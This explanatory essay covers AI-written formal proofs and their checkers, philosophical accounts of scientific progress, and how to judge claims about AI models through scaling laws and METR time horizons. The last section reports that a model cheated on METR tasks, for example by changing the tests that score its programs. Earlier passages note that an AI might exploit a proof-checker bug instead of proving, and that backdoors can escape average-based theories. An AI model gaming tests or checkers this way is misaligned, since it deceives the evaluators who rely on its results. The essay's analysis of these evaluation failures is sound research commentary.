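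Measurement can sometimes turn a conditional promise into a limit on how often something goes wrong. Suppose the car always behaves as promised, and cars in front break the stated limits in at most one emergency stop in 10,000. Then it will hit the car in front in at most one emergency stop in 10,000. Researchers can check how often cars break the limits by recording how hard people brake, without waiting for crashes. They would have to keep checking, because that rate will rise as manufacturers fit better brakes.

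To do the same calculation for the chatbot, a hospital needs to know how often pharmacists miss an error. It could measure this by slipping wrong doses into the orders, but pharmacists may miss more errors after a year in which the chatbot has nearly always been right.

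## What machine-written proofs change

A developer who promises only how her machine will behave still has to prove it, and until recently few had the resources to do so. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce. Dalrymple hoped it would also help people build world models and specifications. In his 2024 critique, Dickson predicted that AI would help with proving but not with modelling and specification, or not in time. By the end of 2026, people could check parts of these predictions.

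### The price of a proof

The usual example of how much human work proofs took before machines could write them is the operating system kernel seL4. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes it as about 8,700 lines of code with a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified it, reported in 2009 that the proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two to design and write the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. At that rate, one person verifies fewer than 500 lines a year.

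Language models were still poor at this work in mid-2025. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* covered CLEVER, a benchmark that accepts a program only if it passes a check in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every method CLEVER's designers tried did poorly.

A year later, OpenAI used Lean to verify its 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This took 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. That figure depends on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of a textbook. It also compares hours of human labour with elapsed time, regardless of how many computers were running. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the saving in time is large.

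Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a harder time at first with Fermat's last theorem. According to the company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, its AI agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of intermediate statements, which they used to choose what to prove next. Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted that good intermediate statements would make the search for proofs manageable.

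People with small budgets report similar gains for software. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how a specialist in formal methods used AI agents and consumer subscriptions to build and verify a system, from the application down to the chip design, in five weeks. He doesn't claim that anyone else could do the same. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs, produced with almost no human labour. The number of theorems shows little, since a trivial theorem counts as much as a useful one, but the project also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

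### Proofs about 123 libraries

The largest test so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are collections of code that other programs use for jobs such as decompressing files.

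The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Claude turned these tests into specifications. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the specification is that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program crash. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all.

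Translating existing tests is a clever way to get specifications, because programmers who knew the libraries had already decided which functions to test and how to call them. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude wrote proofs for 239 such entry points, and that a separate program called Rocq checked them. Rocq can confirm that a proof matches its specification, but not that Claude translated the original test correctly.

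The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Georges Gonthier's landmark 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem was about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to lower the cost a good deal, so such proofs are presumably still too expensive for routine use.

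Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, proposed repairs and proved the repaired programs safe. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination that a fuzzer would rarely try. Another was a security flaw in libexpat, which many programs use to read structured documents.

The guarantees cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. The programs do one thing at a time, contain all the code they need, and run on a RISC-V processor in a simplified model of Linux. Much of the world's software fails at least one of those conditions. A library that never crashes can still decompress a file into the wrong data, but in one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format.

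Anthropic sells access to Claude and Theorem works in verification, so both gain from a good result. The proofs are still easier to trust than most company claims because Rocq checked them.

### Trusting the checker

That trust depends on the checker being correct, and checkers have bugs too. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean to get a bogus proof of Fermat's last theorem marked as checked. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) says the bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The bug doesn't show that Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of the same theorem is wrong. But an AI that searches hard for anything the checker will accept might find such a bug instead of a proof.

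One defence is to use several checkers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean that he and Claude had written to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that support Lean ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The organisations declared full confidence in the result within about a day.

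De Millo and colleagues thought that mathematicians came to trust a proof by reading and using it, but here the trust came first. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand the proof, but that the computer was "way pickier than I am" (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

The two organisations also certified that the Lean statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have agreed on what that hypothesis says for over a century. Software seldom comes with an agreed statement of what it should do, and Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write down how an application should behave before an AI can verify it.

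A program can also fail in places that its proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a bug that let it write past the end of its reserved memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs, and the proof had assumed that this code was correct. A second bug let an attacker stop the program from working, because nobody had written a specification that ruled this out.

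### The specification bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus argue that choosing the right model and specification is the difficult part now that proofs take less work. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with that choice, but much of their evidence comes from other researchers.

Before anyone can verify a queue that several parts of a program use at once, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations another part of the program can interrupt. If those decisions describe the wrong queue, the proof is no use even if it is valid.

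AI often writes formal descriptions of software that are wrong but still pass a checker. Researchers asked Claude to formally describe how Etcd, a database, keeps copies of its data consistent across several machines. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude more or less reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100 per cent on syntax and about 46 per cent on agreement with the real program.

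A false claim can become provable when it is translated into formal language. Researchers gave an AI tool the mistaken step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The tool's formal version required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a proof checker would correctly accept a proof of the claim. Someone who saw only that the proof had passed would think 51 was correct.

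Other studies that Tolmach and Klaus cite found the same problem. One AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematics, of which 89.5 per cent passed Lean's checks but only 60.5 per cent had the same meaning as the original. Having another language model review specifications helps only partly, since in one study such reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, also warns that translations into formal language are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, and so can give false assurance.

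Engineers can avoid some of these errors by using a program that follows fixed rules to translate code into a model. If they find a mistake in a rule, they can correct every translation that used it. They can also run the model and the original program on the same inputs and compare the results. This tests only a sample of inputs, so even a verified program may depend on sampling to show that the model used in the proof matches the code.

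AI-written models and specifications can still be useful when they are unreliable. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, reported that Claude turned some of the company's software into formal models and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that those bugs were real. Even a faulty model can help find a real bug, which a programmer can then confirm in the code.

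### ARIA changes course

Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that Dalrymple set up, put public money behind the advocates' prediction. In its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that has to approve what the system does. ARIA also planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's tools.

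In November 2025 it dropped the plan for that team, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably not have selected any team.

The programme kept the tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, and redirected the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI to their development. It also widened the tools' purpose from controlling physical machines to verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

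Nora Ammann was directing the programme when it published its second thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It will still look for uses such as balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials. Rapid progress in AI made the technical part of the original plan easier but probably left less time for the political part.

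The second thesis also accepts much of Dickson's point about specifications. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme studies how people can write and audit them. The guaranteed safe AI newsletter has changed direction too. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* drops the newsletter's old title, partly because the word "guarantee" does not suggest "swiss cheese", the idea that several imperfect layers of protection can cover each other's holes.

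### Software around a model

Nearly all of these results concern mathematics or ordinary software. Some of that software surrounds AI models, and proofs about it can be useful for safety. For example, an inspector who has verified a network needs to know that the company is running that network. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply.

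FlashProve's developers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (fragments of words) takes about 17 seconds, but running the model with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as usual. The developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, though they warn that their paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match. A proof is just as valid when the model's reply is harmful, for example when it gives instructions for making a poison.

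Engineers could also verify the software that limits what a model can do. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank ways of making AI more secure. Formal verification of security properties, which aims to prevent specific actions such as sending data out without permission, ranked ninth in importance. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. Like the program that overrides the heater, a verified gate can work however capable the model behind it is. But blocking actions may not be enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which stopping most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

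The advocates were right that AI would make proofs easy to produce, and Dickson was wrong if he thought this would come too late for ordinary software. He has been mostly right about specifications. Claude could write them for the 123 libraries because programmers had already written the tests, and it could use a model of the processor because people had designed the processor to follow exact rules. None of this produces a model of a human body or a crowd. It is not yet known whether AI will help create such models in time.

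Machine-written proofs have also helped much less with trained networks. An AI can turn a programmer's reasons for thinking her code is safe into a full proof, but nobody chose a network's weights for such reasons. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal worked on both the 123 libraries and the compact proofs about small transformers. The library proofs cover every input within the stated limits, while the shorter of the transformer proofs guaranteed much less accuracy than the networks actually had, even though the networks were tiny.

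## When incomplete knowledge counts as scientific progress

When Semmelweis made doctors disinfect their hands after autopsies, his explanation of childbed fever was incomplete and partly wrong, but most people would still call it progress. Philosophers of science have tried for more than sixty years to explain why such results count as progress, and they disagree about which results qualify.

Karl Popper particularly needed to explain scientific progress, because he thought that even the best scientific theories were likely to be false. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes him as wanting to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity may not be true but is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

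### Popper's definition

The solar system has eight planets. Someone who thinks it has nine is wrong, but not as wrong as someone who thinks it has nine billion. In 1963 Popper tried to define this difference by comparing the statements that follow from each theory. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies, B implies every falsehood that A implies, and the theories differ in at least one of these respects. If T(A) is the set of truths that A implies and F(A) the set of falsehoods, the condition is

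T(B) ⊆ T(A) and F(A) ⊆ F(B), with at least one of the two pairs unequal.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on Popper's definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the proof. Suppose theories A and B are both false and A is closer to the truth. Then either A implies a truth that B doesn't, or B implies a falsehood that A doesn't.

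Suppose A implies a truth *a* that B doesn't. Since A is false, it also implies some falsehood *f*, and so it implies "*a* and *f*", which is false. B can't imply "*a* and *f*", because it would then imply *a*. So A implies a falsehood that B doesn't, which the definition rules out.

Now suppose B implies a falsehood *g* that A doesn't, and let *f* again be a falsehood that A implies. In standard logic, "if *f* then *g*" is true whenever *f* is false. B implies this conditional because B implies *g*. A can't imply it, because A implies *f* and would then imply *g* as well. So B implies a truth that A doesn't, which violates the definition too.

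The problem arises with two theories about the number of planets, that there are nine and that there are nine billion. The first implies that there are fewer than a hundred, which is true and doesn't follow from the second. Both imply that there are more than eight, which is false. But only the first implies that there are more than eight and fewer than a hundred, so the better theory has a false consequence that the worse one lacks.

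If we compared theories only by the truths they imply, as Popper was tempted to do, anyone could improve a false theory by adding nonsense to it. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" implies everything that "there are nine planets" does. It also implies "if there are nine planets, they are made of green cheese", which is true because there are not nine planets.

### Measuring distance from the truth

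Later philosophers, including Tichý, Risto Hilpinen and Ilkka Niiniluoto, measured how similar the world is to what a theory describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates this with weather that is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" contains three.

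A vaguer claim allows several kinds of weather. Niiniluoto combines the number of mistakes in the most accurate of these with the total number of mistakes in all of them. In a simple version, the distance from the truth is the average of the two numbers:

| Claim | Fewest mistakes | Total mistakes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | 1 | 1 | 1 |
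| Hot | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cold and dry | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Hot or cold | 0 | 12 | 6 |

This measure can rank false claims. It puts "hot, rainy and still" closer to the truth than "hot", which is true but vague. But it also puts "cold, dry and still", which is wrong about everything, closer to the truth than "cold and dry", which allows for wind.

Niiniluoto's general formula scales both numbers from 0 to 1 and lets the user choose their weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), making the first weight twice the second often gives reasonable results. In this example, that ratio ranks "cold and dry" above "cold, dry and still", as most people would, but it also ranks "hot" above "hot, rainy and still". So whether a precise claim with one mistake is better than a vague truth depends on the weights.

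Miller raised a more serious problem. Suppose some people have no words for rain or wind. They call weather "minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. They can describe the same eight kinds of weather that we can. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, then in our terms "cold, rainy and windy" makes one mistake and "cold, dry and still" makes three. In their terms, the first claim becomes "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan", which makes three mistakes, and the second becomes "cold, minnesotan and arizonan", which makes one.

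A defender can answer that rain and wind are real features of the world, perhaps because they have causes and effects of their own, while "minnesotan" is an artificial combination. This answer is convincing for weather, but researchers in a new science may not yet know which features are real, so they can't be sure they are counting the right mistakes.

Scientists don't know the truth, so they can't directly measure how close a theory is to it. Niiniluoto therefore distinguishes real progress from estimated progress. To estimate how close a theory is to the truth, he calculates its closeness to each possible truth and averages the results, giving more weight to the possibilities that the evidence makes more probable. The estimate may be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

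Learning something true can take people further from the truth. Suppose an astronomer believes that there are either 9 or 20 planets, and then learns, correctly, that there are either 8 or 20. She concludes that there are 20. There are actually 8, so she was closer to the truth when she still thought there might be 9.

### Knowledge or understanding

Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, defines progress as the accumulation of knowledge. A belief counts as knowledge only if it is true and the believer has good enough reasons for it. He illustrates the need for reasons with the physicist René Blondlot, who thought he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays, from observations that were known to be unreliable. N-rays don't exist, but Bird thinks that even if they did, Blondlot's belief would have been true only by luck and so would not have been progress.

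In *Scientific Progress* (2016), Dellsén proposed that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world. He calls this an increase in understanding, and he does not require scientists to have good reasons for believing the theory they use. One of his examples is Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, the random jiggling of small particles in a liquid. Einstein showed that if heat is the motion of molecules, such particles must move visibly under a microscope. Many physicists still doubted that molecules existed, and Einstein wrote that his information was too imprecise to tell whether the motion he predicted was the one others had observed. Dellsén argues that Einstein clearly made progress even though he knew neither that the theory was true nor that the phenomenon was real.

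One could reply that Einstein did gain knowledge, because he learned that molecules would explain the jiggling if both were real. Dellsén answers with the example of Nicole Oresme, who believed in the fourteenth century that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If Oresme had invented a theory to explain this, he would have gained the same kind of conditional knowledge, but nobody would call it progress.

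Bird could say that Oresme's conditional knowledge would be a tiny amount of progress, as he says of counting the grains of sand on a beach. He would then need a separate way to measure how much progress each piece of knowledge contributes. Dellsén can say that knowing the number of grains contributes little because it explains and predicts little. He also gives the example of a real correlation between the number of storks around Berlin and the number of births outside the city's hospitals. People can know that the correlation exists, but it doesn't help them explain or predict either number.

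The main difficulty for Dellsén is careful work that explains nothing yet, such as Bird's example of cataloguing the stars. Dellsén replies that collecting data can *promote* progress without *being* progress, as research funding does. His reply is consistent, but a finished star catalogue seems more like a scientific result than a grant does. In *Understanding scientific progress* (2021), Dellsén revised his definition so that progress occurs when scientists publish results that enable anyone to understand more.

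### Solved problems and new facts

Larry Laudan (1977) defined scientific progress by how well theories solve problems, without requiring them to be true. He scored a theory by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of its anomalies and conceptual problems. An anomaly is a problem that the theory fails to solve but a rival solves. Laudan left truth out because he thought scientists could not tell when they had reached it.

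The goat's blood example is a problem for Laudan too. If Oresme and his contemporaries believed that goat's blood split diamonds, a theory that implied this would have solved one of their problems by Laudan's standard. Bird objects that such a solution only "adds falsity to falsity". A defender of Laudan could reply that the theory would have lost credibility once somebody tried the experiment. This reply may show that Oresme was reasonable, but not that he made progress before anyone found the mistake. Solved problems are also difficult to count. Newton's theory predicts where Mars will be at every moment, and it is unclear whether that solves one problem or infinitely many.

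Imre Lakatos (1970) used the term "research programme" for a series of theories that scientists develop over time. By his standard, a programme progresses if each new theory keeps the successful content of the previous one and predicts additional facts, some of which researchers then confirm. This standard makes it harder to rescue a failing theory by adding an excuse for each failure, since an excuse that predicts nothing new does not count as progress.

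Lakatos emphasised facts that nobody knew when a theory was proposed. But most physicists regard Einstein's 1915 explanation of Mercury's orbit as a great success, even though astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. The explanation impressed physicists because Einstein could not adjust anything in his theory to get the right answer. Some of Lakatos's successors therefore ask whether scientists used a fact to construct a theory, rather than when they discovered the fact.

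A successful new prediction does not prove that a theory is true. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel's theory of light turned out to imply a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, and an experiment confirmed it. But Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic substance that filled space, and no such substance exists.

### Tests that could have failed

Mayo (2014) explains that if researchers chose a hypothesis to fit their data, a good fit may be easy to get even when the hypothesis is false. She calls a test severe if a false claim would very probably have failed it. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), she counts data as evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if, and only if, there was one.

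Suppose a sailor suspects that a sharp fall in her barometer makes a storm more likely. She records ten falls, and a storm follows each one. If the falls have nothing to do with storms, the chance of this result is one in ten billion when storms come on one day in ten, but about 35 per cent when they come on nine days in ten. The same ten records are therefore a severe test of her suspicion only in the first case.

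The test would also be weak if she had recorded a thousand things, such as the cook's mood and the colour of the sunset, and reported only the one that best matched the storms. Tests of vague claims are weak too, because such claims can fit any result. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) repeats Popper's complaint that psychologists could explain any behaviour by an "inferiority complex".

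But the data used to construct a claim can sometimes test it well too. Mayo (2008) gives the example of a woman who measures her desk. Her claim about its length comes entirely from the tape measure, but if the desk were much longer or shorter than she claims, a reliable tape measure would almost certainly have shown it.

In *Use-Novelty, Severity, and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives*, Iseda (2022) criticises Mayo for overlooking relevant alternatives. The sailor's records may rule out coincidence but not the possibility that her rule works only in winter. Mayo can reply that a test supports a claim only against the errors it could have detected, so the sailor should claim less until she has tested the rule in summer. This reply is reasonable, but it means that severe tests usually support narrow claims, and scientists still have to decide which alternatives are worth testing.

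### Known falsehoods

The ideal gas law states that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is proportional to its absolute temperature. Physicists derive it from a model that falsely assumes molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the law is accurate to within 1 per cent. At 40 degrees Celsius and a hundred times that pressure, it predicts more than three times the actual volume.

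In *Understanding and The Facts*, Elgin (2007) argues that such falsehoods can be part of understanding and not just a temporary substitute for the truth. A good model makes a feature of the real thing easier to see by leaving out other details. If we halve the volume of an ideal gas at constant temperature, its molecules hit the walls twice as often, so the pressure doubles. Real gases at low pressure behave in much the same way, but the pattern would be hard to notice in a complete list of every molecule's position. A review of Elgin's later book *True Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the similar example of astronomers who treat planets as points when calculating their orbits.

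*Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* objects that these falsehoods are only instruments. On this view, people understand gases because of the truths the model helps them see, such as the effect of collisions with the walls. Elgin's position does not require anyone to believe the model, since scientists can accept an assumption in their reasoning while knowing it is false.

A false assumption helps only if what it leaves out hardly matters to the question. The ideal gas model, for example, assumes that molecules don't attract each other, so an ideal gas never turns into a liquid. The model can explain why a sealed can of air bursts in a fire, but not why steam condenses on a window.

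### A barometer rule and a gas law

The sailor's barometer rule describes a true regularity without explaining it. For a useful model known to be false, suppose that chemists had discovered Johannes van der Waals's 1873 equation first, and that somebody had then proposed the ideal gas law, knowing it was less accurate. Would either the barometer rule or the ideal gas law count as progress?

| Standard of progress | Barometer rule | Simpler gas law |
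|---|---|---|
| Closer to the truth (Niiniluoto) | Yes, unless it combines badly with a false belief | No, because van der Waals's equation is closer |
| More knowledge (Bird) | Yes, once she has enough evidence | Not the law itself, but perhaps the fact that it is nearly right at low pressure |
| More understanding (Dellsén, 2016) | Yes, because she can make correct predictions | Yes, if chemists can explain or predict more with it |
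| Solved problems (Laudan) | Yes, for forecasting | Yes, if it helps to solve further problems |
| New facts (Lakatos) | Not by itself | No, unless it predicts something new |

Dellsén's verdict on the barometer depends on counting prediction as a kind of understanding. The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks understanding requires a correct explanation, so he would say the sailor understands nothing about storms yet. In 2023 Dellsén redefined understanding in terms of what depends on what, for example how effects depend on causes. Knowing the barometer rule doesn't seem to count as understanding under that definition, since the reading does not cause the storm.

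Explanations are also useful in practice because they can show where a rule will stop working. A barometer measures the weight of the air above it, so its reading should fall with altitude. Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this in 1648 by carrying one up a mountain. A sailor who knew only that a falling barometer means a storm is coming would have expected a storm at the top. Her rule worked at sea, but she could not have learned from it that it would fail on a mountain. The theory that air has weight also meets Lakatos's standard for progress, because it predicted a new fact about barometers on mountains.

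The gas law looks like a step backwards if the aim is the most accurate equation. A defender of truthlikeness can reply that the chemists were asking a different question, such as which features of a gas do most to determine its pressure. The simpler law may answer that question better.

Bird similarly replies that although a false theory cannot be knowledge, scientists can know that it is approximately true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that scientists often don't know how large the errors are when they propose a theory, and that some old theories were not even approximately true. Bird's reply works for these chemists because they can compare the simple law with a better equation. It would not have worked for someone who had only the simple law and had never tested it at high pressure.

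### Judging a partial result

Nobody has to settle which definition of progress is correct before judging a particular result. The disagreements suggest what to ask about it:

1. What question does the result answer, and does it answer that question better than what people believed before?
2. Is it true as stated? If it is only approximately true, how large are the errors, and under what conditions has anyone measured them?
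3. If the claim were false, would the test probably have shown it? Which other explanations could the test not rule out?
4. What can people now explain or predict that they couldn't before, and would they know when the result had stopped applying?
5. Which problems does it solve, and which new ones does it create?
6. Has it correctly predicted anything that the researchers did not use to construct it?
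7. If it relies on a known falsehood, does that falsehood make a difference to the question people are using it to answer?

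## Judging partial knowledge about AI models

Three of these standards carry over directly to claims about AI models: a prediction made in advance, a severe test, and a stated scope and margin of error. Three further questions are especially useful for AI:

1. Does the claim hold for models other than the ones researchers fitted it to?
2. Does the method do better than the simplest alternative?
3. Does the result help someone make a better decision?

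People often forget to compare a tool with the simplest alternative. Suppose a tool sorts messages to a chatbot into harmful and harmless, and is right 95 per cent of the time. If 96 per cent of the messages are harmless, a program that calls every message harmless is right more often.

A claim can be useful without meeting all six standards. But researchers and companies sometimes treat meeting one standard as evidence of meeting another, for example by assuming that a formula that fits old data well will also work on new models.

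### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

A scaling law is a formula that relates a network's performance to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. The usual measure of performance is loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in computation. They concluded that developers with more computation should use most of it for larger networks.

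In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 networks and fitted a different formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The formula implies that developers should increase size and data at about the same rate. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a network with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. With a similar amount of computation, it could have trained a network with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for the smaller network. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller network, Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on most of the tests.

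This was a good test because the prediction could easily have failed. Chinchilla was more than four times the size of any network used to fit the formula, and Kaplan's advice implied the opposite result. The formula's stated margins of error were much less reliable. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins so narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500.

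In 2023, OpenAI reported that shortly after it began training GPT-4, it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems fairly well, but found other abilities hard to predict. On one task, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

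An ability can seem to appear suddenly even when the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 60 to 80 to 95 per cent as the model grows. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.6 to 11 to 60 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from scoring answers as all-or-nothing. Scoring each digit makes the trend easier to see, but someone who needs the whole answer still has to know when the model will get it right. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a skill that matters in only a few sentences hardly affects it.

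In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Scaling laws for loss meet most of the six standards, and developers use them to decide how to spend very large sums, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the next model can break into a computer network.

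### Is a theory of deep learning within reach?

Scaling laws describe a pattern without explaining it, as Kepler's laws described the planets' orbits before Newton explained them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and argue that an explanatory theory, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. It would use averages and other summary statistics to describe how networks change during training, much as physicists describe a gas without following every molecule.

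Simon and colleagues are optimistic mainly because nothing about training is hidden. Researchers know the rule that adjusts the weights, and they can record every weight at every step. They can already solve some simplified cases exactly, such as networks whose layers only multiply and add. They can also calculate what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide, which has helped them work out how to adjust training settings for larger networks. However, Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws as an open problem.

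*Quick Paper Review* (2026), a critical response, finds a stronger case for some theory than for a useful one. It argues that the research has mostly explained results people already knew and has given engineers little they can use. The main exception is a method for choosing training settings on a small network and carrying them over to a large one, but the reviewer thinks engineers could have found this by experiment or with a much simpler model. A commenter on the review suggested that the missing piece is a theory of the training data, but the reviewer doubted that this would be any more useful.

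On the evidence so far, the reviewer is right that learning mechanics has produced few successful advance predictions and has rarely outperformed trial and error. But a theory that explained scaling laws could be valuable even if it predicted the loss no better than the laws do, because it could show when they will stop working. For this reason, Simon and colleagues want the theory to include an account of its limits.

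Even a successful theory of this kind would leave many safety questions open. It would predict average behaviour, so it could miss a backdoor that responds to one phrase and hardly affects the average. The reviewer also points out that learning mechanics is not meant to show what any particular network has learned, so inspectors could not use it to audit one.

### Measuring models by the length of their tasks

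METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures abilities more directly. It estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

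The measure has helped people make decisions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, partly because this estimate fitted the existing trend. The range is wide, but presumably even a horizon at the top of it would not have changed that judgement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it.

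In June 2026 the measure failed on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. A model might cheat on a programming task, for example, by changing the tests that score its program. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
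| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it had to extend the curve far beyond the remaining data.

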